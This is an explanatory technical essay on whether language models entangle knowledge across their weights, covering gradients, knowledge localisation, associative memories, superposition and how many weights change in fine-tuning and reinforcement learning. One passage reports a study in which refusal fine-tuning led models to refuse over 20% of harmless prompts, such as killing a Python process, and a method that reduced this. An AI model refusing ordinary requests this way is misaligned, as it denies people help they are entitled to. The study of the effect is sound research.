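# Do large language models entangle knowledge across all their parameters? Dense backpropagation compared with sparse, local and modular training

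## What it means for knowledge to be entangled

Knowledge in a language model is entangled when the parameters that produce one fact also produce many others, so that nobody can find, change or remove that fact alone. People worry about this because training adjusts nearly all of a model's parameters together, over trillions of words, without setting any aside for subjects such as geography or arithmetic. It is harder to settle whether the resulting knowledge is actually entangled, partly because people use the same words for quite different claims.

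### How a language model works and learns

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. A large language model computes these probabilities with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine the output. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). The book also points out that a model can learn many kinds of things by predicting the next token. Completing "The square root of 4 is" teaches it a little arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* teaches it a little literary history. Training adjusts the same set of weights for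 both examples.

The standard network for this job is the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as a stack of blocks, commonly 12 to 96 of them and sometimes more. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers, and every block adds something to it. Attention comes first within a block, and it moves information between token positions. The vector at "in" picks up a weighted mixture of what the model has computed at "The", "Eiffel", "Tower", "is" and "in" itself. For a single attention unit, or head, the mixture at position *i* is

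$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from position *j* and the shares $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one. The condition $j \le i$ means that a position can draw on earlier tokens and on itself, never on later ones.

The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, comes next and processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix of weights, sets negative results to zero (in the original version), and multiplies by a second matrix. These weights are the same at every position but differ from block to block. Jurafsky and Martin give the original transformer's sizes as 512 numbers per vector and an inner MLP width of 2,048. At those sizes, a block has about 2.1 million weights in its MLP layer and about 1 million in attention.

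During training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position in a passage. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and summarizes the mismatch as a single number, the error. For each weight, the gradient measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient for all the weights in one pass. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, reusing at each layer the results from the one above. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to the next batch of text.

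### Why "backpropagation through time" fits loosely

The term backpropagation through time (BPTT) comes from recurrent networks, which are older than today's language models. People often apply it to language models when they say that the models learn through dense BPTT and brains through sparse, local updates. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, which it updates with the same weights at every step. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, defines BPTT as backpropagation applied to such a network after unrolling it along the time direction, starting from the last step. If the third word of a passage matters for predicting the three-hundredth, the error has to pass back through nearly three hundred updates of the summary. Each update multiplies the error by another factor, so it tends to shrink towards zero or explode. Hanada estimates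 that a simple recurrent network typically loses its memory of a word within about ten steps.

An ordinary transformer has no running summary. The position at "in" reads directly from the position at "Tower". *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) compares the longest path that the error must travel between two tokens. Under BPTT, this path grows in proportion to the length of the text. In a transformer it stays constant, though the error still has to pass back through all the layers.

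The loose usage is partly right, because error in a transformer also travels backwards along the text. Suppose the model gives "Paris" too low a probability. The correction passes down through the layers at "in". Wherever attention drew on "Tower", the correction also crosses to that earlier position and continues down through the MLP layers that processed "Tower". Since an MLP layer uses the same weights at every position, the training program adds together the corrections from both places. This happens within one context, the stretch of text that the model processes together. No error passes back into earlier training steps, so "time" here means position in a text, not the order in which the model learned things.

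In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested how much it matters that the error at one position can reach the model's internal states at earlier positions during training. Their "myopic" training blocked this. On an artificial task that rewards computing a quantity early and using it later, the myopic models had normalised errors of about 1 to 1.3, compared with less than 0.1 for ordinary training. A model that always answered zero would have scored 1.26. On natural text, myopic training made small models of GPT-2's kind only slightly worse, apparently because whatever helps to predict the next word also tends to help with later words. The gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. That is tiny by current standards, so the trend is probably more informative than the small gap at GPT-2's size.

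Some newer transformer designs reintroduce recurrence, so the term BPTT is literally correct for them. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes a model in which every layer carries a state from one position to the next. BPTT would have to unroll all those chains together across the whole sequence, so the model is trained with a two-pass parallel method instead. *Rational Transductors* (2026) restricts the recurrence to linear updates, which allows a parallel calculation to produce the same gradients as step-by-step BPTT. The distinction between BPTT and ordinary backpropagation doesn't matter for entanglement, because a recurrent network trained with the first and a transformer trained with the second can both adjust nearly all their weights.

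### Global or local signals, dense or sparse updates

The remaining contrast, between dense and "sparse and local" training, merges two distinctions. The first is where the correction comes from. A global signal is an error computed at the final output and sent to every layer, while a local signal is an error or other cue computed within each part of the network. The second is how many weights change. A dense update changes nearly all of them and a sparse update only a few. Training methods exist that pair either kind of signal with either kind of update.

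| | Dense update | Sparse update |
|---|---|---|
| **Global signal** | Ordinary pretraining: the output error reaches every layer and nearly every weight moves | Memory-slot fine-tuning: the output error selects the change, but only a few slots in a large table move |
| **Local signal** | Layer-by-layer training: each layer has its own error and adjusts all its own weights | Hebbian learning: a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together, and few are active at once |

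Memory-slot fine-tuning, which further trains an already trained model, shows that a narrow change does not require a local error signal. The error can come from the network's output even when the training program allows almost none of the parameters to change. In layer-by-layer training, by contrast, the signal is local because no error passes between layers, but every weight within a layer may still change on every example, and two facts can overlap there as thoroughly as they would under ordinary pretraining.

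People usually attribute the kind of learning in the Hebbian entry to brains, but this is contested. *From brains to AI*, an article from the European brain-research infrastructure EBRAINS, presents a theory in which networks of cortical neurons learn patterns over time from local, real-time signals, without recording their activity and replaying it backwards as BPTT does. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that the neocortex learns by a form of error backpropagation, on the grounds that no other mechanism has both a mathematical basis and a record of producing powerful learning. That argument relies on what works in machines and leaves open how neurons would backpropagate errors. This disagreement makes the brain a poor reference point for the comparison.

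Of the two distinctions, density bears more directly on entanglement, since a weight that never changes cannot store any part of the new fact. But density does not establish entanglement either. For example, adding $uk^\top$ to a weight matrix $W$, where $u$ and $k$ are vectors with no zero entries, changes every weight in the matrix. The output for an input $x$ changes by $u(k \cdot x)$, which is zero whenever $x$ is perpendicular to $k$. If inputs had a component along $k$ only when the text concerned the Eiffel Tower, the update would change every weight but alter the matrix's outputs only for that text.

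Three claims need separate evidence: that an update changes many weights, that a fact is stored in many weights, and that changing one fact disturbs others. Anyone who concludes from how backpropagation works that nobody can edit a model cleanly still has to show how the first claim leads to the third.

### Three meanings of "localised"

Localisation is the opposite of entanglement, and the term is no clearer. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a prominent assumption that a fact sits in a few "knowledge neurons", where a neuron is a single number in one of the network's internal vectors. They think this assumption may be too rigid. Testing it requires defining "sits in", which has at least three possible meanings.

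Representational localisation means that a fact can be read from a small set of the model's internal units. For example, a simple classifier trained on the activity of twenty neurons might recover "Paris" when the model processes new sentences about the Eiffel Tower. Causal localisation means that intervening on a small set of units, such as by switching them off, changes whether the model expresses the fact. Editable localisation means that altering a small region of the weights changes the fact with little effect elsewhere.

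"The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" could be localised in any one of these senses without the others:

- The classifier reads "Paris" from its twenty neurons, but when the researcher switches them off, the model still answers "Paris". The information was available there, and the model was using another copy. Nor does a successful reading show that the twenty neurons are special, since another twenty might do as well.
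- Switching off a few units stops the model from answering "Paris", yet nobody can read "Paris" from them. They might only register that the question asks for a place. In that case the model would also fail to put the Colosseum in Rome, which is why a causal test needs control questions about other landmarks.
- Altering a late layer makes the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome and leaves other answers alone, although switching off that layer beforehand had left "Paris" intact. The new weights override a fact that the model retrieves somewhere else. A successful edit shows that a region can control the answer; it does not show that the fact was there to begin with.

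A fact about a landmark can be causally localised but still hard to edit if the weights feeding the crucial units are also used for hundreds of other landmarks.

All three definitions depend on what counts as a unit and how many units count as a small set. A fact spread over thousands of neurons may correspond to a single direction in the space those neurons span, just as a diagonal line on a map involves both coordinates but is still one line. Networks can store more items than they have neurons by giving the items nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers call this superposition. It makes a fact look scattered to anyone who inspects neurons one at a time, and it allows some interference between items because their directions overlap slightly.

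The fact itself also needs a clear definition. A model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" correctly may answer wrongly when asked which famous iron tower a visitor to Paris can climb. A neuron that matters for one wording may not matter for another, so a claim to have located the fact should hold over a range of questions.

### What would count as strong or weak entanglement

Strong entanglement would mean that researchers could not isolate a single fact in any small set of neurons, directions or weights. Whichever set they edited, changing a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome would also corrupt its answers about the Colosseum, the Louvre or long division to a comparable degree. Correcting or deleting single facts by changing weights would then be hopeless.

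Weak entanglement requires only that facts share weights. Nearly every weight may have changed while the model learned a fact, and the weights that store it may also store many others, but a researcher can still find some region or direction through which to change the answer with little damage. Strong entanglement also requires that the sharing be unavoidable in practice.

If an edit changes a fact across many wordings and leaves the answers to many unrelated questions intact, it refutes strong entanglement for that fact, but a failed edit proves little, since another layer or direction might have worked. Some side effects are also desirable. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. If the model still places it in France, the edit has changed a sentence but not the underlying fact. The number of edits matters too, because one edit might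 barely disturb a model while a thousand could degrade it badly as small overlaps add up.

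## What one training step does to the weights

A training step on "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" gives nearly every weight in a transformer a non-zero gradient. The step's effect on the model's answer to another question depends mainly on how much the internal vectors for that question overlap with those for the training sentence. The number of weights that changed is a poor predictor of this effect.

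### From an output error to a change in every matrix

Most of a transformer's weights belong to matrices that multiply a vector. Consider one such layer, $y = Wx$, at a single token position, so that each output is $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$. Backpropagation delivers a vector $\delta$ to this layer. Its entry $\delta_i$ is the rate at which the training error $L$ changes as $y_i$ changes. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects $y_i$ and no other output, and raising it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises $y_i$ by $\varepsilon x_j$. Its gradient is therefore $\delta_i x_j$, and the gradients for the whole matrix are

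$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta x^\top .$$

This is an outer product, a table of the products of every entry of one vector with every entry of another. *Backward Lens* (2024), a paper on interpreting the gradients of language models, derives the same formula from the chain rule. A weight's gradient is zero only if its input or its output error is zero. For a whole text, the gradient is the sum over token positions, $\sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top$.

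A single position in the text can change all 16.8 million weights in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. Every row of that change is a multiple of the same vector $x$, so just 8,192 numbers determine the whole change. A dense update can therefore be very restricted in how it changes the matrix. A batch of text loosens this restriction because each additional position adds its own outer product.

Backpropagation starts at the output scores. A transformer multiplies its last internal vector by an output matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the error with respect to the scores is $p - e$, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $e$ has a one at the correct token and zeros elsewhere. If the correct token is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.7, the entry for "Paris" is −0.3, and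 the entry for any other token is that token's predicted probability. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so the step adjusts the output matrix's row for every token in the vocabulary.

From there the error travels down the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every block adds its output. A part of a block that turns $h$ into $h + f(h)$ has a derivative equal to the identity plus the derivative of $f$. The identity term carries the error down unchanged, so the lowest block receives it along with whatever the blocks in between contribute. When an error $\delta$ passes back through a weight matrix $W$, it becomes $W^\top\delta$. Each entry of that vector is a weighted sum of all the entries of $\delta$, and would be exactly zero only if the terms cancelled exactly.

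Some weights in the MLP layer can still have a gradient of exactly zero. In the original transformer, a neuron in the middle of the layer outputs zero at any position where its input is negative. The weights leading out of the neuron then have a zero input, and the weights leading into it receive no error, so neither group has a gradient at that position. The neuron's weights go without an update only if its output is zero at every position in the batch. Many later models replace this hard cut-off with a smooth function that rarely outputs exactly zero.

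Attention also passes error back to earlier positions. The error at $v_j$ is the sum of $\alpha_{ij}\delta_i$ over all positions $i$ that attend to it. The attention shares $\alpha_{ij}$ also come from a softmax and are all positive, so every earlier position receives some of the error. Some error also flows into the matrices that determine the shares.

The first clear exception is the input embedding table, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. If a token doesn't occur in the batch, its vector isn't used and has a zero gradient, unless the model uses the same table as its output matrix. The second is a mixture of experts, where a sub-network also has a zero gradient if the router sent it no tokens. These weights may still change, because common optimisers carry over momentum from earlier steps and shrink all weights slightly at each step. Many non-zero gradients are also tiny, so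 how many weights visibly change in practice has to be measured.

### A dense update that leaves another answer alone

Let a layer have two inputs and two outputs, and train it on the input $x = (1, 2)$ with the output error $\delta = (0.5, -1)$. The gradient is

$$\delta x^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a step size of 0.1, all four weights change, by −0.05, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. For the input $x$, the output changes by (−0.25, 0.5), which is the intended correction. For another input, $x' = (2, -1)$, the first output changes by $-0.05 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0$, and the second by $0.1 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0$.

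This is the update $uk^\top$ described earlier, with $k = x$ and $u = -\eta\,\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The input $x'$ is perpendicular to $x$. An input of (2, 1) has a dot product of 4 with $x$, compared with 5 for $x$ with itself, so its output moves four fifths as much as the output for $x$. The weight change is the same in both cases, and the outputs move by different amounts only because the inputs overlap with $x$ by different amounts.

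The example doesn't show that a real network stores its facts separately, though, because inputs that are perpendicular at one layer may overlap at another. The same step also changes the layers below, so the vector that arrives as $x'$ is slightly different afterwards. Accounting for that requires considering all the weights together.

### How learning one example changes another

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how training on one example changes a language model's predictions on another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the underlying formula step by step. Let $x_u$ be the example used for the update, $y_u$ its correct answer, and $x_o$ an example that someone merely observes. After one step,

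$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) = -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u) + O(\eta^2).$$

Gradient descent changes the weights by $-\eta$ times the gradient of the error on $x_u$. By the chain rule, that gradient is the product of the effect of the scores on the error, $G$, and the effect of the weights on the scores. Multiplying this weight change by the effect of the weights on the scores for $x_o$ gives approximately the change in those scores, $-\eta K G$, because the calculation treats the scores as linear in the weights over one small step. The factor $A$ then converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities.

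$G$ is the gap $p - e$ between the prediction for $x_u$ and the correct answer. It sets the strength and direction of the push, so training again on a fact that the model already predicts with near certainty disturbs very little.

$K$, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures the overlap between the two examples' gradients. For each example, every output score has a gradient that lists how each weight affects it, and $K$ contains the dot products between one example's gradients and the other's. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and "tangent" refers to the straight-line approximation at the current weights. If $K$ is zero, learning $x_u$ does not change the answer to $x_o$ to first order, no matter how many weights change.

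The outer-product formula gives each linear layer's contribution to $K$. At a single position, it is the dot product of the two prompts' inputs to the layer multiplied by the dot product of the two signals that come back from the output scores. Two prompts therefore interfere through that layer only if both dot products are nonzero. If their inputs are similar but their returning signals are perpendicular, they don't interfere there. $K$ sums these products over all the layers and, for longer texts, over pairs of positions.

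$A$ accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. It equals $I - \mathbf{1}p^\top$, where $p$ is now the prediction for $x_o$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and it subtracts the probability-weighted average change from the change in each score. Suppose the only possible answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "Berlin", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the Eiffel Tower. Training on "Paris" produces $G = (-0.4, 0.3, 0.1)$. If the model's probabilities for the Colosseum are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and $\eta K$ is 0.1 times the identity, the step raises the probability of "Paris" for the Colosseum from 0.1 to about 0.106 and lowers "Rome" from 0.8 to about 0.793. A single change of this size is harmless, but the harm would build up over a thousand changes in the same direction.

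The formula also explains a side effect of trying to delete a fact by running training backwards, which raises the error on "Paris". The score of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. Ren calls the resulting concentration of probability the squeezing effect. Deleting a fact this way therefore tends to teach the model a specific wrong answer instead of leaving it uncertain.

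Ren first demonstrates the formula on handwritten digits. After one step of training on an image of a 4, the network also gave the label "4" a higher probability for an image of a 9, while its prediction for a 0 hardly changed. The size of $K$ varied considerably during training, but after roughly the first 30 passes through the data, the ranking of which digits affected each other most stayed fairly stable. In another project, Ren and three co-authors used $K$ to sort pairs of training examples. Some pairs were nearly interchangeable, some barely influenced each other, and in others learning one example reduced the model's confidence in the second. So even within one small network, some pairs of examples are more entangled than others.

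For language models, the one-step formula sums the influence of every token in the training answer. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied it to models fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, using 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The models also learned to refuse more than 20% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The gradient overlap between harmful prompts and these harmless ones was high throughout fine-tuning. This is only a correlation, but an intervention provided stronger evidence. When the researchers first trained the models to push the two groups' internal vectors apart, both the overlap and the needless refusals fell. They approximated $K$ and considered only the first token of each answer, which is a real simplification but a reasonable one for refusals.

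### Where the first-order account fails

The formula drops terms of order $\eta^2$, which are negligible for a single update if the step is small and the gradients are bounded. The same $K$ is less reliable for predicting the result of many updates, because training changes the gradients from which $K$ is computed, and two questions with no overlap at first may have some after a million steps.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig et al., 2023) gives two conditions under which a fixed kernel describes training: a linear approximation must closely match the change in the outputs, and the gradients must stay close to their starting values. In experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often, but not always, met these conditions when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word after a meaningful prompt. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language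 Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) adds a penalty that keeps the weights near their pretrained values, and proves a bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. The bound still grows with training time, and too strong a penalty may make the model worse at the new task. Pretraining from random weights involves far larger changes, so it's hard to see how a kernel computed at the start could predict much about the finished model.

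The effect of a training step also depends on the optimiser. The perpendicular example assumed plain gradient descent, but developers commonly train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately. Malladi and colleagues approximate Adam early in training with a rule that keeps only the sign of each gradient. In the two-by-two example, the signs are 1 and 1 in the top row and −1 and −1 in the bottom row. Applying this matrix to $x' = (2, -1)$ gives (1, −1) instead of (0, 0), so the step now changes the output for the second input.

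In a layer with thousands of dimensions, I would not expect this to matter much for unrelated inputs.

A random input is also nearly perpendicular to the vector of signs, so the exact zero becomes a small number. Later in training, even the sign rule fails. Malladi and colleagues cite a proof by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

### A weight matrix as a memory for facts

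The outer product also suggests a way to picture stored facts. Let a key $k$ be the vector that reaches a layer when the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and let $u$ be the output that favours "Paris". Adding $uk^\top$ to the matrix stores the association, because multiplying by $k$ then returns $u$ (if $k$ has length one). Storing $n$ facts in this way gives

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i k_i^\top .$$

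This is an associative memory, a model from the early 1970s. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) shows that gradient descent can produce a weighted version of it. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) note that a single step on a suitable error function gives exactly the sum above. Every fact in the memory involves every weight, but if you know a fact's key and output, you can remove it completely by subtracting its outer product.

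However, a query with key $k'$ also retrieves some of the other facts, because each stored pair adds $u_i(k_i \cdot k')$ to the output. This cross-talk vanishes only if the keys are perpendicular, and random keys nearly are. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length one typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$. A newly stored fact therefore typically changes the output for an unrelated key by under 2% of the length of a stored answer.

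When two keys are related, editing the fact stored under one also affects the other. Suppose that the keys for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre have an overlap of 0.6, and that the matrix currently returns the "Paris" vector for both. Adding $(u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}})k^\top$ to the matrix, where $k$ is the Eiffel Tower's key, changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. If the two answer vectors are perpendicular, the Louvre's score for "Paris" falls from 1 to 0.4 and its score for "Rome" rises from 0 to 0.6, so the matrix now favors Rome for the Louvre too. Practical editing methods use a more careful update, but overlapping keys are still a problem for them.

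Small overlaps also accumulate. After $n$ random additions, the individual contributions partly cancel, and the length of the combined noise grows as $\sqrt{n/4096}$. At 4,096 facts, the noise is as long as the stored answer. That sounds fatal, but a language model doesn't need to reproduce the answer vector exactly. It only has to give the right answer a higher score than every wrong one, and the noise points in a random direction that has little to do with any particular candidate. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, put the noise in a single score at about $\sqrt{n}/d$, where $d$ is the dimension. The highest of $n$ wrong scores is then around $\sqrt{2n\log n}/d$, compared with about 1 for the right answer. For $d = 4096$:

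| Facts stored | Length of the noise | Noise in one score | Highest wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 4,096 | 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 600,000 | 12 | 0.19 | 0.98 |

Barnfield and colleagues proved that the limit implied by this estimate is sharp. As the sizes grow, some matrix can retrieve all $n$ random associations if $d^2$ exceeds $2n\log n$ by any fixed proportion, and no matrix can if $d^2$ falls short of it by any fixed proportion. For $d = 4096$, the limit is roughly 630,000 facts. The plain sum of outer products needs $d^2$ to be about $8n\log n$, which lowers the limit to about 170,000 facts, because with so many queries a few will fail by chance. The proof reaches the higher limit by reserving a small block of coordinates to repair the failing queries. Past that limit, errors are unavoidable, though the right answer can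 stay near the top of the ranking.

Overlap between keys makes this capacity possible. A linear memory with perpendicular keys could hold only 4,096 facts in the same matrix, one for each dimension. Storing about 150 times more requires some entanglement.

### Capacity in bits per parameter

At the limit of 630,000 facts, the matrix stores roughly 0.7 bits per weight. Selecting each fact's answer from 630,000 candidates takes about 19 bits, and the matrix has about 27 weights per fact. This estimate applies to this idealised memory with random keys, and a trained transformer could store more or less per weight.

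Nichani and colleagues proved that the number of facts an MLP memory with two matrices can store also grows nearly in proportion to its number of weights. When they trained small memories of both kinds, the largest number of associations that each could learn with at least 99% accuracy grew as predicted. For transformers, they cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models of different sizes on synthetic facts and found that capacity grew almost linearly with the number of parameters.

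Measuring capacity per parameter can't tell us whether a network stores each fact in separate weights or spreads it across many. A model that gave each fact its own 27 weights would show the same linear growth as one that spread every fact over the whole matrix. The measurement also can't tell us where in the network the facts are. Nichani and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer can hold a full set of synthetic facts in either its attention matrices or its MLP layer, as long as the chosen part is large enough.

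### Superposition and why networks accept overlap

The near-perpendicular keys of an associative memory are a case of superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features (properties of the input) into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

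Overlap between features causes errors only when they are active together, so it does less harm when features are rarely active. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, shows that in the pentagon case, if two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, reading off one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which two features point in opposite directions along a single line. A network that discards negative values reads each correctly unless both are active. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, this happens once in 10,000 inputs. Using the line for only one feature would lose the other entirely, so training is likely to favour sharing it.

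Shi and colleagues review a classical lower bound on the total squared overlap of unit vectors in a space with fewer dimensions than vectors. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, it implies a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.0156, almost exactly the 1/64 that random directions already have. Training can't lower that average and can only change which features overlap. Ideally, the larger overlaps would be between features that seldom occur together.

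The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, as *Math for AI safety* explains, but the number of random associations that a square matrix can hold grows slightly more slowly than the square of the dimension. A layer can therefore distinguish far more keys than it can store answers for. Shi and colleagues report a similar gap for computation, where a network needs much more width to compute a large family of yes-or-no features than to represent the results.

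Neurons that respond to several features are only weak evidence of such overlap. Shi and colleagues take two features with perpendicular directions and rotate them by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features' directions are still perpendicular.

### From toy models to trained ones

Elhage and colleagues wrote of their results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The same caution applies to the associative memory, mainly because its keys are random. *Birth of a Transformer* points out that the inputs to a transformer's matrices are often sums of several embeddings. Two prompts about Parisian landmarks share some of the terms in those sums, so their keys tend to overlap by much more than 1/64. If 60% of a key's squared length comes from a part shared with another key, and the remainders are perpendicular, the overlap is 0.6, as in the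 Louvre example.

The memory also stores each fact once, at equal strength and in one matrix. A language model's training data may repeat a famous fact thousands of times and include an obscure one only once, and several of the model's layers may contribute to a single answer. Extra copies of a fact could protect it from an update elsewhere, but they would also make it harder to remove.

On balance, the theory suggests that strong entanglement of unrelated facts is unlikely and interference among related ones is likely. How much interference occurs depends on the overlaps in the actual trained model, which are hard to measure. Researchers choose a toy model's features and can look up their directions, but they have to estimate both in a language model. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few learned directions.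 But Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Researchers can compute the gradient overlap $K$ without identifying any features, but an exact calculation requires a table with a row for every vocabulary token and a column for every weight, so Lu and colleagues used an approximation at 7 billion parameters.

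## Which weights change in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

When a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after a stage of training, anyone can compare them and count how many changed. Researchers have mostly done this for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two kinds of training that follow pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Both methods normally allow every weight to change. Supervised fine-tuning usually changes nearly all of them, but reinforcement learning often leaves more than half at their original stored values.

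That is surprising, since nearly every weight has a non-zero gradient at each step. The way computers round numbers explains much of it. The comparisons also leave out pretraining, where a model learns most of its facts.

### Sparse changes in almost every matrix

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) for ten models and seven training algorithms, including DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning had changed roughly 5–30% of the weights, and supervised fine-tuning 85–94%. Even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

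The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of weights changed in nearly every matrix. Only the layer normalisation weights, which rescale the internal vectors, hardly changed. The changes to each matrix also had more than 99% of the maximum rank, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix. By contrast, a gradient from one token position fills the whole matrix but has rank one. High rank is weak evidence of complexity, though, because changing only the diagonal of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, or one weight in 4,096, already gives full rank.

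The researchers then repeated the training from the starting model, updating only the weights that had ended up different the first time. The new model matched or beat the fully trained one, averaging 41.9% against 40.3% on five tests after DPO, and no weight differed between the two by more than 0.0001. The closeness of the weights is less impressive than it sounds, because at the learning rate used, 0.0000005, a weight needs around 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001.

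Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model already finds probable. When they fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same, even though this was supervised training. DPO on unfamiliar answers changed more than 92% of the weights. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged, compared with 69.8%).

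### How the counting rule affects the result

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Mukherjee and colleagues counted two bfloat16 values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times stricter, between 12% and 50% of the weights in each of their checkpoints count as changed. For one model, the stricter tolerance raises the share from 4% to 28%.

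Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Path Not Taken* that a fixed tolerance misses changes in small weights. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, although the two values are more than a hundred bfloat16 steps apart. Their relative tolerance is small enough that a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. By this rule, reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

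The rule's effect is clearest for DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview, which two groups measured. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of merging separately trained models, used the fixed tolerance and found 70% of the model's weights unchanged, while Zhu and colleagues found 45.5%.

| Study | Interval | A weight counts as unchanged if | Unchanged after reinforcement learning | Unchanged after supervised fine-tuning |
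|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whole run | It moved by at most 0.00001 | 68.5–96% | 6–15% |
| Wu and colleagues | Whole run | It moved by at most 0.00001 | 47–86% | 2–60% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Whole run | Its bfloat16 value is identical | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |

The difference between the two kinds of training remains under the stricter count. When each was used to train the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, supervised fine-tuning left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 68.3%. This tendency has exceptions. Wu and colleagues list one supervised model with 60% of its weights unchanged and one reinforcement-learning model with only 47%.

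### How rounding hides a dense update

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 400 steps. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value.

The training program keeps a master copy of each weight in a 32-bit format, which can record very small changes. Before the model processes any text, the program rounds each master weight to the nearest bfloat16 value. Bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps are wider for larger weights. A change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight usually disappears in the rounding.

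Consider a weight of 0.02 and a step of 0.000003, which is the learning rate in these experiments. (With Adam, a typical step is about as large as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient.) The bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.000122 apart:

$$0.019897, \quad 0.020020, \quad 0.020142.$$

The program rounds 0.02 to 0.020020. After one upward step the master weight is 0.020003, which rounds to the same value, so the model's behaviour doesn't change. The rounded value changes only when the master weight passes the midpoint between two neighbouring values. The upper midpoint is 0.0000806 away from 0.02, or 27 steps, and the lower one is 0.0000415 away, or 14 steps. The lower midpoint is closer because 0.02 is slightly below its rounded value.

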